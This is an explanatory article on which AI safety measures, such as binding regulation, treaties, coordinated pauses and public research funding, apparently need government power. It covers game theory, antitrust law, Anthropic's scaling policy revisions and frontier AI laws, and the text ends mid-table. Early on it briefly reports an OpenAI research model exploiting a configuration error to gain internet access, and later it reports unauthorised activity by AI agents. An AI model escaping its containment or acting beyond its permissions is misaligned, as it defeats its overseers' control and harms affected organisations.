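# Binding regulation, treaties and large public research funding as AI safety measures that only governments can carry out

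## What the claim says and which government powers it rests on

Proposals for reducing the risks of advanced AI differ widely in who could carry them out. A single company can test its model before release, and a charity can pay a few researchers to study how models fail. But advocates of binding regulation, treaties between countries and very large programmes of public research often say that only governments can deliver these measures. If they are right, everyone else who worries about AI can advise, persuade and prepare, but cannot carry out the measures themselves. If they are only partly right, what others can do depends on which part of the claim holds.

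The claim is that some safety measures need a government because they work only if they cover parties that have not agreed to them, such as rival companies, foreign states and unwilling taxpayers. Companies, charities and campaigners can bind only themselves and those who sign contracts with them. A government can make rules for everyone on its territory, make treaties with other countries, and collect taxes.

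In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models while it repaired its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI needed no outside approval to pause its own training, but it could not order Anthropic or Google to pause theirs.

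The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that in June the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter demanded that Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, though it would have ignored the same letter from a competitor. The law firm note Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The department later lifted the order.

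### Frontier models, developers and compute

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms doing it at five to ten. A regulator could know every one of these firms by name, but one might also hope that so few firms could agree on safety measures among themselves more easily than thousands could.

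Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Laws often use it to define which models they cover, such as any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Governments can also control compute physically, because inspectors can count chips and customs officers can stop them at a border, whereas algorithms are much harder to control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield discusses four possible institutions, including domestic regulation and a treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive to take part in each.

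Governments can also use control of compute to enforce a pause. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, is for the US government to mandate a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running the models they already have.

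### The three powers

Coercive law is the power to make rules that apply to people whether or not they agree, and to punish or prevent violations. Governments can use it to impose fines or to order a product withdrawn, and frontier developers have begun to ask for the second kind of power. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that models above a compute threshold should have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. By October Anthropic was telling California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block such a model, according to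 CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

The binding regulation that safety advocates usually want is a rule that exists before the breach and applies to every developer alike. Coercion alone does not meet that standard. The Commerce Department's June order was coercive, but critics objected that there was no rule behind it. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the US executive branch can sanction an AI company without a specific statute, predetermined rules or a duty to publish its reasons. Cato is a libertarian think tank that dislikes most regulation, but the observation doesn't depend on that.

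Treaty-making is the power to make commitments to other countries that are binding under international law. The case for AI treaties starts from the limits of domestic law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in the United States would leave developers elsewhere free to build systems that could do damage everywhere. James Cleverly made much the same point as British foreign secretary when he defended inviting China to the Bletchley summit on AI safety.

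Companies can lobby over a treaty but cannot be parties to one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected many AI governance institutions to admit only sovereign states and others to admit companies and civil society too, with a mix of binding and voluntary norms. Simon Chesterman argued in Just Security (2023) that international organisations are badly suited to the direct participation of companies, and often oppose it, even though private firms dominate AI. The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance includes companies alongside governments and academics, but it cannot impose obligations on states.

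Taxation is the power to collect money from people whether or not they agree with each use of it. It matters here partly because it gives governments a lot of money to spend, and partly because a government, unlike a company with shareholders, need not earn that money back. A government can therefore fund work whose benefits are spread so widely that no one gains enough to pay for it themselves.

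### Three readings of "only"

People who say that only governments can do something may mean that others lack the authority, the means, or a good enough reason to do it. Evidence against one of these claims often does not refute the other two.

In the legal reading, the claim means that private actors lack the authority to enact these measures. A company cannot pass a statute or ratify a treaty. This is close to true by definition, but it is narrow, because a measure also involves writing standards, testing, and finding out when developers cheat. Under Amodei's June proposal, either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing, but only the government could block a release.

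In the practical reading, the law would let private actors do the job, but they lack the money, access or information. A charity may run a ten-billion-dollar research programme if it has the money, and an outside laboratory may study an unreleased model if the developer grants access. Intelligence services can learn things about foreign AI projects that a think tank has no lawful way of learning. Such claims can go out of date because they depend on who has money and access in a given year, and in AI both have been moving towards companies. Chesterman reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, while Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. He also notes that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022. These figures are old, but they cast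 doubt on the assumption that the state is the actor with the means.

In the incentive reading, private actors have the authority and the means to act but too little reason to do so. Economists have described several ways this happens.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its AI agents. Those organisations had no say in how the company trained or tested its models. A developer that bears only part of the cost of an accident tends to spend less on preventing it than the full cost would justify.

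A public good is something that people can benefit from even if they didn't pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for detecting when a model deceives its users would be a public good, because competitors could use it for free and its inventors would still have it. Each company therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay for the work.

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Every frontier developer might prefer a slower race, but any that slows down alone loses customers to the others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent for self-restraint failing under this kind of pressure, in which the need to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

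A dispute from September 2026 shows the difference between the readings. More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. The critics are right about legal authority, because the signatories' employers can slow their own work whenever they like.

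The incentive reading can be defended on the grounds that each company can stop itself but not the others. That defense is weaker when the heads of the companies say publicly that they want the same thing, as Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk did that month, because they could then sign an agreement. Part of the reason they don't is antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, could treat a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions protect companies only in part. So one thing companies may need from the government is permission to coordinate, which is a much smaller request than regulation.

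The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) runs into each of these limits in turn. First, Anthropic commits on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. The next step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, some forms of which "will require government support". The third is coordination with authoritarian states, which is a job for governments. Anthropic can take the first step alone, but extending it to every company is a matter for regulation, and Amodei calls on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

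At first sight, treaties fit the legal reading best. Binding regulation fits it too, but the incentive reading explains why anyone wants the regulation, since a company could adopt every safety rule on the list without a law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's case for a law, which is that it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Research funding does not fit the legal reading, since anyone may pay for research. The practical reading is probably correct for universities and charities but less convincing for the companies. A firm that can spend a billion dollars on a model can afford a large safety programme, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. But such a firm may lack a reason to pay for results that its competitors will use, so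 research funding belongs mainly under the incentive reading.

| Measure | Power it needs | Closest private equivalent | What the equivalent lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation | Coercive law | Voluntary commitments, or a pacing agreement between companies | Any hold on a company that refuses to join or later drops out; clear protection from antitrust law |
| Treaties | Treaty-making | Cross-border industry agreements and forums that mix companies with governments | Authority to commit a state, or to hold one to its word |
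| Large public research funding | Taxation | Company safety budgets and philanthropy | For companies, a reason to fund what rivals can use free; for charities, the scale |

### What does not follow from the claim

Even if a government is necessary for one of these measures, its involvement does not guarantee that the measure happens and works. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The government could have bound these companies, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that they agreed to all of it voluntarily and that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

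Congress also does not always use the powers it has. In September, a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. CNA reported in late October that Congress had left for its pre-election break and the proposal had not advanced. Governments hold back partly because they face a collective action problem of their own. Chesterman found that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little because they fear driving innovation elsewhere, and Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

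A government that uses the power might also make things worse. The American Conservative argues that pacing rules would create a cartel, because established companies can afford the burden and new ones cannot. Chesterman, who is far friendlier to regulation, also thought that the largest companies were calling for it at least partly to raise their competitors' costs. This is a reason to look at who claims that the measures need a government, since frontier developers now do, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

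Government is also not necessarily the best place to work just because only governments can act. In its guide *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, argues for government jobs on other grounds. It expects the US federal government to be the world's most consequential AI regulator, and thinks that putting ideas into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than having them. It also says that a lot of AI policy work happens upstream, in research organisations and advocacy groups, and that government roles carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other paths in AI governance.

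The field has long distinguished the levers that each actor holds from the pathways by which other people influence how that actor uses them. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, treats the two separately. Only a court can convict a burglar, but few people would conclude that someone who wants fewer burglaries should become a judge. That choice depends on how many good judges there already are, whether the police bring them cases, and whether the person would be good at it.

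## Why companies cannot bind one another

Every frontier developer may prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down first. A simple game between two companies shows how this can happen and why the remedy depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If the temptation is large, someone has to force the companies to be careful, but if it is smaller, they may only need someone they trust to check on them.

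### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The payoffs are in arbitrary units that cover profit, reputation and the chance of a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Going fast is better by 1 either way, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

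This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because after both companies have promised to be careful, each still gains 1 by breaking its word. In a single round, good information doesn't solve it either, because a company that knows its rival has stopped still does better by speeding up.

Now suppose a fast company facing a careful one gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would harm it badly or because customers wouldn't pay much for the lead. Being careful is now the best reply to a careful rival, since 3 is more than 2.5, but being fast is still the best reply to a fast one, since 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p to A on average, and being fast is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 1.5p.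 Being careful is better when p is above two-thirds.

In an assurance game, trustworthy checking could be enough without coercion. If an inspector can confirm that B has stopped, p rises towards 1, and A's own interest then leads it to stop too. With several companies, though, the checking has to be very good. Suppose that A has four rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, and that a single fast one would spoil the arrangement. The chance that all four are careful is about 66 per cent, which is just too low.

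Checking can also sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies play it repeatedly. Suppose that each stays careful until it catches the other cheating, and then goes fast permanently. A company that cheats gets 4 a round until it is caught and 1 a round afterwards, instead of 3 throughout. Let d be the value that a company puts on the next round relative to the current one. If catching a cheat takes k rounds, a company does at least as well by staying careful as long as d to the power k is at least one-third. Cooperation can therefore withstand a delay of up to ten rounds if d is 0.9, but only three if d is 0.7.

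All of this assumes later rounds in which to punish the cheat. A company that expects the first developer of self-improving AI to keep its lead forever has little reason to care about those rounds, so it is back in the one-round game. A fine of more than 1 for going fast would make being careful the better choice in either game, whatever the rival did.

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's statement that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, this describes an assurance game, in which Anthropic's best response to a careful rival is to be careful too.

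There are reasons not to take Anthropic's statement entirely at face value. In both games, A gains when B is careful, whatever A does, so even a company that meant to cheat would have reason to say it would follow if others paused. "Expect" is also weaker than "promise". Anthropic may well mean it, but its statement doesn't show what the other companies' payoffs are, and a single company with a strong enough temptation to cheat could ruin the arrangement for everyone.

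The essay also set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, and someone would have to decide what triggers the pause and what lifts it. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would mostly change which developer led, and warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

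### What companies have promised so far

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it and that no laboratory paused. He argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. His explanation fits either game, so we can't tell from the letter's failure whether good checking would have been enough.

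At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Read literally, this promise commits a company to stop even if its competitors continue. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed one, so a company could technically keep its promise by setting thresholds it did not expect to reach.

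The best-documented promise of this kind is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The original policy used "if-then" commitments, which required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

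The original policy partly worked. In a post explaining why it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the original led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but others can check the dates and the laws.

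Anthropic writes in the same post that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but in practice it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

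Some safeguards for higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. RAND judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

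Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and central records of all its critical AI development. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, reasoning that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

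An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will hold back. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

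This is how a sensible player behaves in an assurance game, taking care when the other players do. The appendix contains no commitment to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worries most people.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its change log, version 3.1, of April 2026, states more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This freedom is much weaker than a duty to pause. The same revision introduced the idea of pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

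The definition of a highly capable model, on which the main promises in the appendix depend, also changed. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July definition requires Anthropic to conclude either that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or that AI's contribution to research had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. It also makes clear that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. There are reasonable arguments for these changes, and the company published them. But it could make the changes without asking anyone outside the company. Its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance structure.

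Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. People had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself so that it could not give in to temptation later.

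The case against the rewrite is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are careless, and the new policy makes no promise for that situation. Anthropic also dropped the old commitment before keeping it had required any sacrifice, since the situation Anthropic feared had not yet arisen, according to version 3.0. If the company best known for caution will not keep such a promise, there is little reason to expect its rivals to keep theirs. By November, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally.

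Karnofsky's defence is a decent answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word. But it doesn't help anyone who hoped voluntary commitments could replace law, because he concedes that the policy never bound the company in the way many readers thought.

### Why a contract may be illegal

If promises are too weak, the companies could try a contract. Suppose A and B agree that whoever goes fast must pay the other 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating on a careful partner now gets A 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by being careful. If B cheats, A gets 2 by being careful but only 1 by also cheating, because the two payments cancel out. The contract therefore makes being careful the better choice whatever B does, without involving a regulator.

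The companies would still need a court to enforce the contract, and antitrust law may forbid them to sign it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* how an American court would approach an agreement to pause.

The court would first ask whether there was an agreement. A company that stops training without an express or implied understanding with its rivals hasn't made one. American courts have declined to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch one another and behave similarly.

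If there was an agreement, the court would judge it under one of two standards. Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like a restriction of output.

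Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an output restriction if they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist without some cooperation between competitors. In a case about college football, the Supreme Court gave the example that teams have to agree on the size of the field before there can be a game to sell. AI companies can sell models without agreeing to pause, so they would probably have to argue that courts have little experience with this type of agreement.

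Winning that argument might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Under the rule of reason, a court asks only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, so it would not consider the main argument for a pause, which is that the public would be better off with less competition.

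Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void.

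The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which GovAI published in 2023. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models too. Nobody publishes related research.
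4. The developer contains the model and finds out why it failed, with outside help if necessary, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, this pause happens only when a test reveals a danger. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Getting companies to do so is difficult, and the four versions of the proposal differ mainly in who makes the companies pause.

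| Version | What makes a developer pause | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | High, because a court may see a plain restriction of output and condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails | In between: easier to defend, but one company's failure still reduces another's output |
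| Legal requirement | A law, which a regulator enforces | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Apart from a law, voluntary pausing is the legally safest option for companies, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because nobody monitors or enforces it. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between desirability and feasibility, although they eventually want a legal requirement. They also guessed that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but stressed that they were not experts in antitrust law. Felstead, a lawyer, is less optimistic. He thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, but he still sees a risk that the arrangement functions as a joint restriction of output.

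A pause between companies is more likely to hold if it has firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating. But as Felstead points out, these features also help to prove that the companies made an anticompetitive agreement.

OpenAI's charter shows how a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting would presumably need the other project's consent, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Felstead thinks such an agreement could violate Section 1, depending on the facts.

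Antitrust law is reasonable here, because companies could use a pause to protect their profits. Alaga and Schuett themselves worry that a leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its rivals. If several auditors were involved, a developer that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

Antitrust law gives companies a good reason not to agree a joint pause, but it is much less of an obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have arranged to share safety information. Felstead thinks that most cooperation on safety would probably survive a legal challenge, so antitrust law is a rather poor reason for companies not to share what they learn about safety.

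### Who could give permission

The government could remove much of the antitrust problem without regulating AI, using measures that companies can't grant themselves. It could publish guidance on what companies may do together, or create a safe harbour, meaning a defined kind of cooperation that the law will not punish.

The quickest route is through the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. In 2000 they issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those in which the partners held no more than 20 per cent of the market. Frontier developers hold most of their market, so that zone would not help them, but Felstead suggests that new guidelines could include a zone for AI safety, or state that the agencies would judge such work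 under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating how it may respond to a specific plan. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

Guidance is seriously limited because the agencies can only say what they themselves intend to do. A private plaintiff could still sue over a pause that both agencies approved of, and a later administration could take a different view.

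Only Congress can remove the threat of private lawsuits under federal antitrust law. It has already reduced that threat for research joint ventures. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses. Felstead suggests limiting the exception to specific safety triggers and requiring the process to be transparent, reviewable and temporary.

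Congress also created an antitrust exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would do the same for risks from frontier models. It would cover exchanging information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. An agreement to stop training may not count as assistance, so a bill meant to permit pauses should probably include such agreements explicitly.

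Congress could instead require developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because it would largely remove the antitrust problem, but also the least likely in the near term.

How much a safe harbour would achieve depends on the companies' incentives. If each company would prefer to keep an agreement as long as the others did (an assurance game), permission to cooperate and good checks on compliance might be enough. If each would gain by breaking the agreement even when the others kept it (a prisoner's dilemma), they would also need permission to write penalties into the contract, and the penalties would have to be large. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company can choose to breach a contract and pay the penalty, so they suggest tying the penalty to revenue. A contract also would not bind companies that refuse to sign it, including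 foreign competitors.

### Slowing down without an agreement

In 2026 two leading companies slowed down without any agreement, although the prisoner's dilemma predicts that they wouldn't. OpenAI was the first, pausing training for 11 days after its security failure in September.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei described the six-week training delay as proactive and said it was not a response to a security or safety risk. Anthropic planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and set up computing systems that would better protect its model weights from theft. Amodei wrote that such setbacks had caused "costly delays".

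Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the training delay could last longer than six weeks and that smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime. Amodei considered a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

These pauses are evidence against the strict version of the game. In the table, a company that is careful alone gets 0, but it could get 1 by going fast. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway, either the 0 is too low or the pauses were too small to count as "careful" in the game, and probably both are true.

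A company that repairs its own defences gets part of the benefit. OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop training models that could get out onto the internet, because it would face the lawsuits and lose customers if one did. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Nolan reports that its shares, which had begun trading only eleven days earlier, jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors may reward caution enough to make up for part of the lost time. If being careful alone were worth 1.5 instead of 0, a company would choose it even against a fast rival.

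On the other hand, the pauses were short. Stopping for eleven days or six weeks may do little to weaken a leading developer's position, and both companies could resume training whenever they chose. Neither pause depended on what a competitor did or obliged a competitor to do anything. Neither company has faced the much harder test of pausing for many months while a less careful rival took the lead. These pauses therefore do not show that companies will stop when doing so would badly weaken their position.

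The public statements of that autumn were attempts to replace separate pauses with a common pace. The September statement by laboratory employees, known as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, suggests that many people in the industry would welcome an assurance game. But apart from chief executives such as Amodei, most signatories can't decide what their companies do.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further, because Anthropic could act at once on its promise to let in outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators with an employee's access could notice if a company was still training after claiming to have stopped, which is the kind of checking that an assurance game needs. It would work best if they could tell the other companies what they found, but this again raises antitrust concerns. Felstead warns that exchanging commercially sensitive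 information, such as planned release dates, can help competitors coordinate even without a formal agreement. The pledges are also as easy to withdraw as the old commitment to pause.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. The president's backing may make each company more confident that the others will keep up the practices they agreed to. But signatories face no legal penalty for going fast, so their incentives stay much the same.

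Amodei soon asked for more, in a November essay that he presented as "Part Two" of the one from September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Scripps News reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third-party organisations, stronger risk assessments that also cover the models companies use internally, and measures to prevent recursive self-improvement.

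Exame reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on the capabilities of its successors. For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The longer wait may partly reflect caution about an untested idea, but one would also expect it from a company that can accept a delay four to six times as long if its rivals have to accept it too.

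## How binding safety rules work

Anthropic can decide for itself to wait 14 days before it uses a new model in research on the next one. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation would be harder to arrange, because someone would have to define which companies and models the wait covers, detect when a company starts early, and act against it. Private bodies can do a lot of this work by writing standards, testing models and inspecting laboratories, but only for developers that agree to it, so the law matters for those that don't.

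### The laws so far

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety rules for developers of advanced models. In Congress, the most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It had not become law by the start of December 2026.

| Law | When it applies | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
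|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Makers of models above 10^25 training operations, and of others that the Commission designates | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
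| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; the largest also publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
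| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Publish reports and frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours, admit auditors | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Illinois passed SB 315 in the first half of 2026. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related state laws on frontier safety.

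The laws in California and New York mainly require disclosure. Amodei says Anthropic supported laws of this kind because in 2023 and 2024 it expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Making developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents would at least produce evidence for more precise rules later. But a company with a poor safety plan may still comply with a disclosure law by publishing the plan and following it.

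Under the European law, which is stricter, companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is the only enacted law in the table with an explicit power to take a model off the market.

### Who has to comply

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft they had released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it was still a long way from passing.

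Trahan is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the text ten days later, so the July version remains the only one with exact terms.

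The July bill has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Duties it adds |
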